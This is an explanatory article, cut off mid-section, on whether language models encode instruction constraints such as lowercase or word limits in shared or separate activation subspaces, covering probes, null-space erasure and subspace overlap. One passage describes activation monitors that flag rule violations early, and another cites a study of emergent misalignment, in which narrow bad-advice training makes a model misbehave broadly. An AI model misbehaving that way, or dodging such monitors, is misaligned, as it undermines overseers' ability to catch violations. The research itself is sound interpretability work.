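# How language models represent the constraints they are told to follow: one shared subspace or a separate one for each

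## What it means for constraints to share a representation

Large language models follow instructions about the form of an answer as well as its content. A user can ask for a reply in lowercase, under fifty words, as a bulleted list or without a certain word, and will usually get it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, want to know how models represent these constraints internally. A model might have a single representation of "follow the constraint" that serves every kind, a separate representation for each kind, or a common core with parts specific to each kind.

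To see what a representation is, take one short prompt: "Write a product description for a steel water bottle. Use only lowercase letters."

### Tokens, layers and activations

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then changes these lists, one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) covers three models whose activations hold 896, 2,304 and 4,096 numbers and which have 24, 26 and 32 layers, respectively. Whatever the model has taken from the prompt about water bottles or lowercase must be in these numbers, because nothing else connects the prompt to the answer.

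A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the activation at the end of the prompt can reflect the word "lowercase" a few tokens earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of neurons that works on each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers already there. The running total is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

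$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream within that layer, after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Applying the formula layer by layer shows that every activation is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To follow the lowercase constraint in the water bottle example, the model has to give "the" a higher probability than "The".

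An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the numbers. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations, much as a tabletop is a two-dimensional slice of a room. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate. A layer can write information into one subspace for a later layer to read, while other layers use other subspaces. The information stays there unless a later layer deletes it. An attention head, one of several parallel units in the attention part of a layer, works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The paper also explains why researchers look for directions in the residual stream instead of reading single numbers. Rotating the whole stream, along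 with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior, so no single position in the list has a special meaning.

Much of the work on constraints relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property of the text can correspond to one direction $\phi$ in the model's activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures the strength of the property by how far the activation $h$ extends along $\phi$, and adding $\phi$ to the activation changes what the model does. For example, activations would extend further along a lowercase direction when the user has asked for lowercase, and adding that direction should make the model write in lowercase even when nobody has asked.

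Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts have such directions, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has good support from simple classifiers and from steering, which means adding a vector to activations while the model writes. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and the survey treats linearity as a useful approximation. A model could therefore encode a constraint in a way that a search for directions would miss.

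### Constraints and base requests

In the water-bottle prompt, "Write a product description for a steel water bottle" is the base request and "use only lowercase letters" is the constraint. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) defines a constraint as a self-contained, modular instruction that a user can add to many different base requests. One of its examples pairs "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON, a structured data format. Because the two prompts differ only in the constraint, a researcher can study how a model follows the constraint separately from what it knows about football.

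Some prompts divide into a request and a constraint more cleanly than others. Rocchetti and Ferrara used the prompt pattern "Generate a sentence with 10 chars", which has very little left once the constraint is removed. They regard the division as artificial and judge an answer against the whole prompt. Their objection has some merit, since a lowercase essay on bicycles would satisfy the constraint in the water-bottle prompt but not the request. Shared representations are hard to study without the division, though, because a researcher who cannot vary the constraint while holding the request fixed cannot tell which of the two an activation reflects.

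Terms vary across this literature, and "task" is easy to misread. Rocchetti and Ferrara use it to mean a constraint, such as a word count. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, use it to mean the base request and call the constraint an "instruction".

Most of the studies draw on one benchmark, IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it at Google from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. The types fall into nine groups:

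- keywords, such as including a word, avoiding one, or using a letter a set number of times
- length, in words, sentences or paragraphs
- format, such as bullet points, a title or JSON
- content, such as a postscript or placeholders in square brackets
- letter case, including all lowercase
- the language of the answer
- punctuation, with a ban on commas
- fixed openings and endings
- combinations, such as repeating the prompt before answering it

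To make the prompts, the team attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to each base request. They used a language model to remove contradictory prompts, such as one that asks for five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to rephrase the rest, then edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts. IFEval gives each answer a strict score, which checks the answer as written, and a loose score, which also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line. For example, if the instruction is to use only lowercase, a product description that is lowercase except for the opening line "Sure, here it is:" fails the strict test because of its capital S but passes the loose one.

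In 2023 GPT-4 followed 83.57 percent of the individual instructions on the strict score, and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S followed 55.76 percent. Comparing activations between success and failure requires plenty of examples of both. Heo and colleagues had to leave the keyword-frequency constraint out of part of their analysis of the small model Phi-3 because the model met it every time. The experiments on representation mostly use small open models, whose weights researchers can inspect and which fail often enough to study.

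IFEval is limited for this purpose because it leaves out instructions that a program cannot judge, such as "write with a funny tone", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) lists a similar limitation, that results on checkable constraints may not extend to subjective or open-ended ones. One would expect a model to represent tone differently from word count, so Rocchetti and Ferrara built nine constraints of their own, which include sentiment, toxicity, topic and formal or informal register as well as countable properties.

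IFEval's other weakness is that it pairs each instruction type with its own set of about twenty base requests, so activations for two constraints may differ only because the requests are about different subjects. Heo and colleagues addressed this with IFEval-simple, in which five constraint types share the same 100 base requests. *RealControlBench* (2026) similarly applies five constraint types, including lowercase, to a shared set of questions.

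### Three hypotheses

Let $S_c$ be the subspace of a model's activation space that encodes information about a constraint $c$. The three positions are claims about how these subspaces relate to one another.

- **One shared subspace.** $S_c$ is the same subspace $S$ for every constraint. A classifier that learned from lowercase prompts would rely on the same directions as one that learned from word limits, and each would work on the other's data.
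- **A constraint-specific subspace for each.** The subspaces for different constraints have no directions in common, and a classifier for one constraint would do no better than guessing on another.
- **A shared core.** $S_c = S_0 + T_c$, where $S_0$ is common to all constraints and $T_c$ belongs to $c$ alone. A classifier for lowercase would carry over to word limits in part.

Constraints can share a representation to different degrees. If the shared core $S_0$ holds nearly everything, they occupy close to one shared subspace, and if it holds almost nothing, they are effectively separate. An experiment should therefore measure the amount of sharing and compare it with the amount expected by chance. Chance overlap may not be zero. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe as plausible but unproven, models encode more features than their activations have dimensions,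 so unrelated features are only nearly orthogonal. They also warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several ways the model encodes it, so two constraints can look separate because an experiment found a different part of each.

The effects of instruction tuning are weak evidence for one shared subspace. Instruction tuning trains a chat model further, after it has learned to predict text, on examples of instructions and good responses. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), instruction-tuned models generally did better than their untuned counterparts on tasks absent from the tuning, although one of them, T0, gained only a little. Rocchetti and Ferrara report a common assumption that tuning gives a model a general ability to follow instructions, which would suggest a general representation. But a model that already had many separate skills from its first training could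 learn from tuning when to use each, and it too would handle new instructions well.

One argument for separate subspaces is that constraints demand different abilities. To write a sentence of exactly thirty characters, a model has to keep a count, which is awkward because tokens do not show how many letters they contain. To keep a review positive, it needs to know what praise sounds like. To avoid a banned word, it only has to recognise the word before writing it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces training constraints that target copying from the input, counting and formatting as skills that models lacked, and so treats instruction following as several abilities that can be independently weak or strong.

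Constraints might share a core representation because each one requires the model to keep following an instruction from the prompt while it writes hundreds of tokens about something else. That part of the work could be common to all constraints even if counting words and judging tone are not. Sharing could also occur only within groups, so that word and character limits use one counting skill while formal register and sentiment share a different skill. On this compositional account, models meet constraints by combining a limited set of reusable skills, and no core has to be common to all constraints.

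### Request, satisfaction and components

Constraints can share one subspace at one stage of the model's processing and have separate subspaces at another, because "the representation of a constraint" can mean several things.

One representation that constraints might share is the request representation, the part of the activations that encodes which constraint the user asked for. Stolfo and colleagues study it by subtracting the activations for a plain request from those for the same request with a constraint. Constraints can't share this representation completely, in the sense that the activations for "use only lowercase letters" and "use under fifty words" must differ somewhere, because the model writes differently for each. But constraints could share a general signal that some constraint is in force, or a common subspace in which each constraint has its own position.

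Constraints could also share a satisfaction signal, which represents whether an answer will meet the constraint or, once there is text to check, whether it does. Heo and colleagues look for this signal by comparing cases where the model obeyed with cases where it failed. A model may register the request for lowercase and still write "Stay Hydrated" as a headline, so knowing what the activations encode about the request is not enough to know what they encode about success. If the signal were fully shared, one direction would separate "met" from "not met" for every constraint.

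The components are the attention heads and neurons that carry out the constraint. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for them by copying the weights of individual heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its untuned original and measuring how much this reproduces the tuned model's internal response to the instruction.

Sharing at one stage does not imply sharing at another. A single attention head could carry the lowercase request and the word-limit request forward from the prompt in two unrelated directions, so the component would be shared but the representations of the requests would be separate. Separate groups of neurons could also count words and detect capital letters, then write whether each constraint is met along the same direction. An experiment that finds separate representations of the requests therefore does not settle whether the model has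 a general representation of success.

### Monitors and steering

Whether constraints share a representation affects how a model can be monitored. Heo and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant for a user with bad knees, which must leave out every exercise that strains them. If activations show early on that the answer is going to break that rule, the operator could step in before the user reads it. With one shared satisfaction signal, a single monitor would cover this rule and any other, including rules nobody foresaw when building it. With constraint-specific signals, each rule would need its own monitor, and a new rule could not be monitored until someone had collected examples of success and failure for it. If the signals were partly shared, a general monitor would work on new rules but miss more violations than a dedicated one.

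Whether constraints share a representation also matters for steering. If a common direction encodes how strongly a constraint applies, pushing along it could strengthen whatever constraint the prompt contains. It could not produce lowercase in particular, because a direction common to all constraints does not distinguish lowercase from brevity. Stolfo and colleagues instead compute a vector for each constraint, and for word inclusion they need a new one for every word, each from about 20 example prompts. This takes little work for a handful of known constraints but becomes a burden when users can invent their own. A steering direction that worked for all constraints would remove that burden.

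## How to test whether two constraints share a subspace

Researchers can't observe the subspaces $S_c$ directly, so they infer them from classifiers trained on a model's activations. They use four tests. They compare classifiers for single constraints with one classifier for all constraints. They test a classifier on a constraint left out of its training data. They delete the directions one classifier relies on and check whether another classifier still works. Finally, they measure the angles between subspaces.

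### Specialist and general probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for the lowercase constraint, a researcher collects answers that meet the constraint and answers that fail it, runs the model over them, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for successes and low for failures. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far $h$ extends along it, with $b$ setting the cutoff. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early influential example. They trained such classifiers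 separately from the network and compared how well they worked at different layers.

If successes and failures are equally common, a probe that guesses has an accuracy of 0.5. Some studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's cutoff, which matters when a probe trained on one constraint is tested on another. For example, activations for word limits might all lie further along $w$ than activations for lowercase, so the cutoff learned on lowercase would put every answer on the same side. Accuracy would then fall to 0.5 even if the probe still ranked the successes above the failures.

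A specialist probe is trained on one constraint, and a general probe on all constraints pooled. Rocchetti and Ferrara train both kinds on nine constraints, using logistic regression for the linear probes and a small network with 128 hidden neurons for the nonlinear ones. For examples of a violated constraint, they use correct answers to other prompts, such as a good twenty-word sentence paired with a prompt that asked for five words. If these examples were broken text, a probe could score well by detecting bad grammar.

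### A worked example with nine constraints

The scores are easier to interpret after working through a case where the true arrangement is known. Suppose that activations for answers that meet constraint $c$ scatter around a point $m_c$, that activations for failures scatter around $-m_c$, and that the scatter is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe for $c$ points along $m_c$. A probe with any direction $w$, and its cutoff at zero, has an accuracy on constraint $c$ of

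$$\mathrm{Acc}(w,c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top m_c}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The fraction is the distance of the class mean from the cutoff, in units of the noise.

We first model the shared-core hypothesis as $m_c = s + u_c$, where $s$ is the same for all nine constraints and $u_c$ is specific to constraint $c$. We assume that $s$ and the nine $u_c$ vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so $m_c$ has length $\sqrt{2}$.

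- A specialist scores $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$ on its own constraint.
- The general probe points along the average of the nine means, $s + \tfrac{1}{9}(u_1 + \dots + u_9)$. Its squared length is $10/9$, and so is its product with each $m_c$. It scores $\Phi(\sqrt{10/9}) = 0.85$ on every constraint.
- A specialist scores $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$ on a constraint it was not trained on, because the two means have only $s$ in common.

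Now suppose the signal is just as long but the constraints share nothing, so that $m_c = \sqrt{2}\,u_c$. Specialists still score 0.92. The general probe's weight is spread over nine unrelated directions, so it scores $\Phi(\sqrt{2}/3) = 0.68$. A specialist trained on one constraint and tested on another scores 0.50, the same as guessing. If the constraints instead share everything, so that $m_c = \sqrt{2}\,s$ for every constraint, all the probes learn the same direction and every score is 0.92.

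The general probe scores below the specialists both when the constraints share a core and when they share nothing, so a gap rules out only full sharing. The gap is 0.07 with a shared core and 0.24 with no sharing, but its size distinguishes the two cases here only because we know the length of the signal and the number of constraints. With two unrelated constraints in the pool instead of nine, the general probe would score 0.84, about what it scores with nine constraints and a shared core.

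A small gap between the general probe and the specialists also doesn't show that constraints share a direction. If nothing is shared but each class mean lies 6 units from the origin, the specialists are almost perfect and the general probe scores $\Phi(2) = 0.98$. Rocchetti and Ferrara are right to call a general probe that matches the specialists only initial evidence of a shared representation. A gap can also appear when the constraints fully share a direction, because a general probe has a single cutoff. If the activations for different constraints have different midpoints along that direction, the cutoff will suit some constraints badly.

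### Transfer to an untrained constraint

Transfer distinguishes the two hypotheses when the general probe cannot. In the example, transfer is 0.76 with a shared core. With nothing shared, it is 0.50 regardless of signal strength.

Researchers run the test in two ways. Rocchetti and Ferrara test each specialist on every other constraint, which gives a grid of scores. Heo and colleagues train on all instruction types but one, test on that one, and report the AUROC. The results are not directly comparable. In the shared-core example, a probe trained on eight constraints has an accuracy of 0.83 on the ninth, against 0.76 for a single specialist, because training on several constraints averages out most of the parts specific to each one. The scales also differ, since the specialist's accuracy of 0.76 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84.

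The average transfer over the grid can hide groups of constraints that share a direction. Suppose the nine constraints form three groups of three, with one direction for each group and none common to all nine. If transfer is 0.92 within a group and 0.50 between groups, the average is 0.61. A weak core common to all nine constraints could produce the same average, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the whole grid.

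A transfer accuracy well below 0.5 is also evidence of sharing. For example, if one constraint requires the word "dog" and another forbids it, a probe trained on the first might simply detect "dog" in the answer. It would be wrong almost every time on the second constraint, because the same direction separates successes from failures in reverse. Reading a transfer accuracy of 0.08 as "no transfer" would miss that the two constraints use the same direction.

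Weak transfer is harder to interpret. If $s$ supplies only an eighth of the squared length of $m_c$, transfer in the example drops to 0.57, which could easily be mistaken for chance in a noisy experiment. Transfer clearly above chance can also mislead, since two datasets may share some other cue. For instance, the failures might be shorter than the successes in both. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that truthfulness probes transferred between datasets at rates that at first appeared to support a universal encoding of truth. After further analysis, the paper concluded that the transfer had another source and that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

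### Null-space projection

The third test removes information instead of reading it. It uses iterative null-space projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) developed to remove attributes such as gender from word embeddings and other text representations.

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its direction $w_1$.
2. Delete that direction from every activation: $h' = h - \dfrac{w_1^\top h}{\lVert w_1\rVert^2}\, w_1$.
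3. Train a new probe on what remains, take its direction $w_2$, and delete that too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does little better than guessing. Rocchetti and Ferrara stop when test accuracy falls below 0.55.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry some of the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent.

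The deleted directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are weight vectors that form the rows of a matrix, so the space they span is called the probe's rowspace. The null space contains every vector at right angles to all of them. If $P_{\text{row}}$ is the matrix that projects an activation onto the rowspace, then $P_{\text{null}} = I - P_{\text{row}}$ projects it onto the null space. For a yes-or-no property, each round removes one dimension, and each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.

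To test whether constraint $A$ shares information with constraint $B$, a researcher finds the rowspace for $B$, deletes it from the activations for $A$, and runs $A$'s probe on the result. Rocchetti and Ferrara measure the damage as a normalised accuracy drop:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - 0.5}$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracy of $A$'s probe before and after the deletion.

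A drop of 0 means that deleting $B$'s directions did not affect $A$'s probe, and a drop of 1 means that it reduced the probe's performance to chance.

In the nine-constraint example, one round of deletion removes all the linear information about a constraint. If everything is shared, deleting the lowercase direction lowers the word-limit probe's score to 0.50, a normalised drop of 1. If nothing is shared, the drop is 0. With the shared core, the score falls only from 0.92 to 0.89, a drop of 0.08, even though half the squared length of the word-limit signal is common to all constraints. The drop is small because the lowercase probe points along $s + u_1$, which is 45 degrees away from $s$, so deleting it removes only part of $s$. The word-limit probe can also still use its own direction, $u_2$. A drop close to zero is therefore weak evidence for separate subspaces, because a substantial shared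 core can also produce one. Deleting the general probe's direction is more informative because that direction lies close to $s$. The drop is then 0.22 with the shared core and 0.03 with nothing shared.

The normalisation also magnifies small changes in weak probes. A fall from 0.90 to 0.87 gives a normalised drop of 0.075, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 gives 0.30. A constraint that probes can barely decode may look highly dependent on the others for this reason alone.

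### Principal angles and the overlap score

The fourth test compares the subspaces themselves. Two lines have one angle between them, and two $k$-dimensional subspaces have $k$ principal angles, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) defines one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two such vectors that are at right angles to the ones already used.

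In practice no search is necessary. Let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, meaning that they have length 1 and are mutually at right angles. The singular values of $A^\top B$, which any linear algebra package will compute, are the cosines of the principal angles, a result that *JIVEAdapter* (2026) credits to Björck and Golub (1973). The overlap score is the average squared cosine:

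$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal.

For a small example, take two planes in three dimensions. The first contains $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$, and the second contains $e_1$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Multiplying each basis vector of one plane by each basis vector of the other gives

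$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosines are 1 and ½, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the direction $e_1$ and differ in their second direction. The overlap is $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac14) = 0.625$.

Whether 0.625 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average, and a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace captures on average $k/d$ of the vector's squared length. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of $k/d$. For planes in three dimensions that is 0.667, so the overlap in the example is slightly below chance. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their overlap is at least 0.5. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, two random 10-dimensional subspaces have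 an expected overlap of 0.0024, and 0.625 would be far above chance. If the subspaces have different dimensions $p$ and $q$ and the score divides by the smaller, the chance level is the larger dimension divided by $d$.

Some studies instead report the principal angles between subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees, so it treats angles near that value as practically orthogonal.

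Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares the overlap between subspaces with the overlap expected by chance. The paper studies how training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave broadly. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, with all six pairs between 0.479 and 0.545. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is $4/5120 = 0.00078$, and the measured average is 657 times as high.

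Even a score that far above chance needs to be compared with more than random subspaces. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with contrasts in style, the overlap between domains was even higher, at 0.801, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in every domain. It was more useful to test whether the persona subspace lay inside the style subspace. Their overlap was 0.182, so about 82 percent of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. In studies of constraints, two subspaces might similarly overlap only because both reflect an extra sentence in the prompt.

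Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compared the subspaces for different reasons for refusing a request, such as copyright and deception. The raw overlaps were high, largely because every category aligned with the model's choice between refusing and complying. They removed the two directions most closely tied to that choice and compared the categories again. Some pairs then had low overlap and others high, with an average of 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, against 0.0005 for random two-dimensional subspaces.

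Uniformly random subspaces can also be too weak a baseline. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the residual stream's variance in the middle layers of ten models. If two 10-dimensional subspaces both contained that direction, their overlap would be at least 0.1, about forty times chance. This problem is worse for some models and tokens than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token position cut the direction's share from 97 percent to 3 percent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent.

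*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering experiments, offers stronger baselines. One uses random directions from the eight-dimensional subspace in which activations vary most. Another randomly flips the signs of the differences between paired examples before averaging them, which keeps the data and the procedure but breaks the link to the labels. For probes, the equivalent would be shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole procedure and comparing the resulting subspaces.

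An overlap near zero is plausible in a trained model. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every joint combination would have taken 242 dimensions, but the models used about ten, with each process in its own orthogonal subspace. If a large model treated word limits and tone as independent in this sense, their subspaces might well be orthogonal too.

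### What each hypothesis predicts

The numbers in the table come from the nine-constraint example. For the overlap score, each constraint's subspace is the single direction its probe finds.

| Test | One shared subspace | Shared core | Separate subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probe, against 0.92 for specialists | Matches them: 0.92 | Falls short: 0.85 | Falls well short: 0.68 |
| Transfer of a specialist | As good as on its own constraint: 0.92 | Above chance but reduced: 0.76 | Chance: 0.50 |
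| Transfer after training on the other eight | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop after deleting another constraint's rowspace | Complete: 1 | Small: 0.08 | None: 0 |
| Overlap score | 1 | Between chance and 1: 0.25 | Chance, $k/d$ |

The overlap of 0.25 understates the shared core. The lowercase subspace is the plane spanned by $s$ and $u_1$, and the word-limit subspace is the plane spanned by $s$ and $u_2$. These planes overlap by 0.5. A probe finds only the direction $s + u_c$ in each plane, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart, which gives the overlap of 0.25. A subspace taken from a probe contains what separates success from failure in the training data, but the model may encode more than that about the constraint.

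### Probes can read what the model does not use

All of these tests start from information that a classifier can extract, but the model may never use that information. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that linear probes of six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, could read the number of items the model had counted at every depth tested. The readings were most exact in the early layers. Interventions showed that the models did not use that linear signal at the point where they produced their answers. Similarly, a probe might track the length of an answer perfectly while the model exceeds its word limit.

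To find out which features a model uses, a researcher has to intervene on them, because inspecting the probe's weights is not enough. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truthfulness probe into smaller features and removed them from the model in groups. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behavior.

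*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one such intervention, in which Elazar and colleagues removed a probe's directions and measured the change in the model's own performance. Rocchetti and Ferrara call their erasure test causal ablation, but they feed the edited activations to another probe instead of having the model write an answer with them. A high normalised drop therefore shows that two probes rely on overlapping directions, but it does not show that two constraints depend on the same part of the model.

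*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger test, which is to change activations in one task with directions found in another. The paper studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Probes find the months arranged in a circle, which suggests that the model rotates around it. The researchers trained probes on plain addition, used their directions to change the activations for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and shifted the model's answers toward the ones they had chosen. They also copied the part of the activation that held the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model often answered February, the fourteenth month counting from January. The model was adding in base 10 for every task and did not use the calendar circle to compute the sum. A similar test for constraints would change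 activations along a direction found on prompts that ask for lowercase, then check whether the model becomes more or less likely to respect word limits.

Probes can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property. A probe can memorise which words go with which label, so researchers check how well it learns control tasks, which assign random labels to words. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) summarises wider criticisms by Belinkov (2022), including that scores are hard to compare across tasks and sensitive to quirks of the dataset. Both problems matter for the general-versus-specialist test, which compares scores from nine datasets. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The survey of the linear representation hypothesis cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences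 more accurately than comparable linear probes.

### Erasure can remove too much or too little

Iterative projection keeps deleting directions until probes fail, and the later directions may have little to do with the target. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds that Ravfogel and colleagues used with a single projection along the line between the two class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, judged by which words remained neighbours and how similar they were. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection also shortens the activations, so enough rounds shrink them toward zero. If deleting the lowercase rowspace damages a word-limit probe, the cause may therefore be a shared direction or the number of directions deleted.

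If the procedure needs forty rounds for tone and three for JSON, deleting the tone rowspace could hurt the JSON probe more than deleting the JSON rowspace hurts the tone probe, even if the two rowspaces share only one direction. A useful control is to delete the same number of random directions. Sharma and colleagues used this control when they removed subspaces from running models, and removing random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than removing the learned ones.

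The procedure can also leave information behind, because it removes only what linear classifiers can use. After the 35 rounds on word embeddings, a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85 percent accuracy. Two constraints could share a nonlinear signal that survives the deletion, and the normalised drop for linear probes would not show it.

### Subspaces from different layers are hard to compare

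Probes for different constraints often work best at different layers. Rocchetti and Ferrara take each constraint's rowspace from the layer where its probe works best, so they sometimes project activations from one layer onto a rowspace from another. This comparison has some basis because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction written early can persist. But layers can also rotate and transform what they receive, as Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge. They argue that the method still works because it groups related constraints even across distant layers. This is some evidence that large similarities survive, but it does not show how much of the measured distance between two constraints is due to the distance between their layers.

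Two constraints read at different layers, such as 3 and 20, could have a low overlap even if the model represents them identically at any given layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the tuned lens, which reads a model's next-word prediction from its intermediate layers, uses a separate affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) for each layer. If one map does not suit every layer, the same information probably lies along somewhat different directions at different depths. One check would be to compare a constraint with itself across layers. If the lowercase subspace at layer 3 has an overlap of only 0.2 with the lowercase subspace at layer 20, then two different constraints could be expected to score at most about 0.2 across those layers.

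## How a requested constraint is encoded in the prompt

Stolfo and colleagues studied how a model encodes a requested constraint by reading its activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of the answer. In a chat model, this token is usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### How to make an instruction vector

The method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the constraint, such as the water-bottle request with and without "Use only lowercase letters." The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activation at the last token of each at some layer, and subtracts the activation without the constraint from the one with it. One such difference still depends partly on water bottles, so the researcher averages over $N$ base requests:

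$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for base request $i$ alone and $x_i^+$ is the activation for the same request with the constraint. The average $v$ is the instruction vector, and $u$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

Stolfo and colleagues used about 450 examples for each format constraint. They had GPT-4o remove the constraints from IFEval's prompts and then add every format constraint to every bare request. Every constraint is therefore paired with the same base requests, as in IFEval-simple.

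To steer the model, they add $c\,u$ to the residual stream at one layer and at every token. For format constraints they set the size of the push with

$$c = \bar z - x'^\top u$$

where $x'$ is the activation they want to change and $\bar z$ is the average projection onto $u$ among prompts that contain the constraint. If lowercase prompts average 30 along $u$ and the current activation extends only 12, then $c = 18$ and the new activation extends exactly 30. They chose the layer for each constraint by trying several on held-out prompts, and rejected layers where the steered text became abnormally predictable, which is a sign of repetition.

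The last prompt token is a good place to read a requested constraint. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of steering vectors on three chat models, with targets such as mentioning coffee, writing with many emoji, or refusing. Vectors from the last token of a prompt succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over the tokens of finished answers that showed the behavior. They also compared a prompt that set up the target behavior with a copy that kept only the final question and the start of the answer. The two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the activation was unrelated to the target. Subtracting the shared part raised the success of averaged vectors in Gemma from 28.8 to 86.3 percent.

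### How well the vectors work

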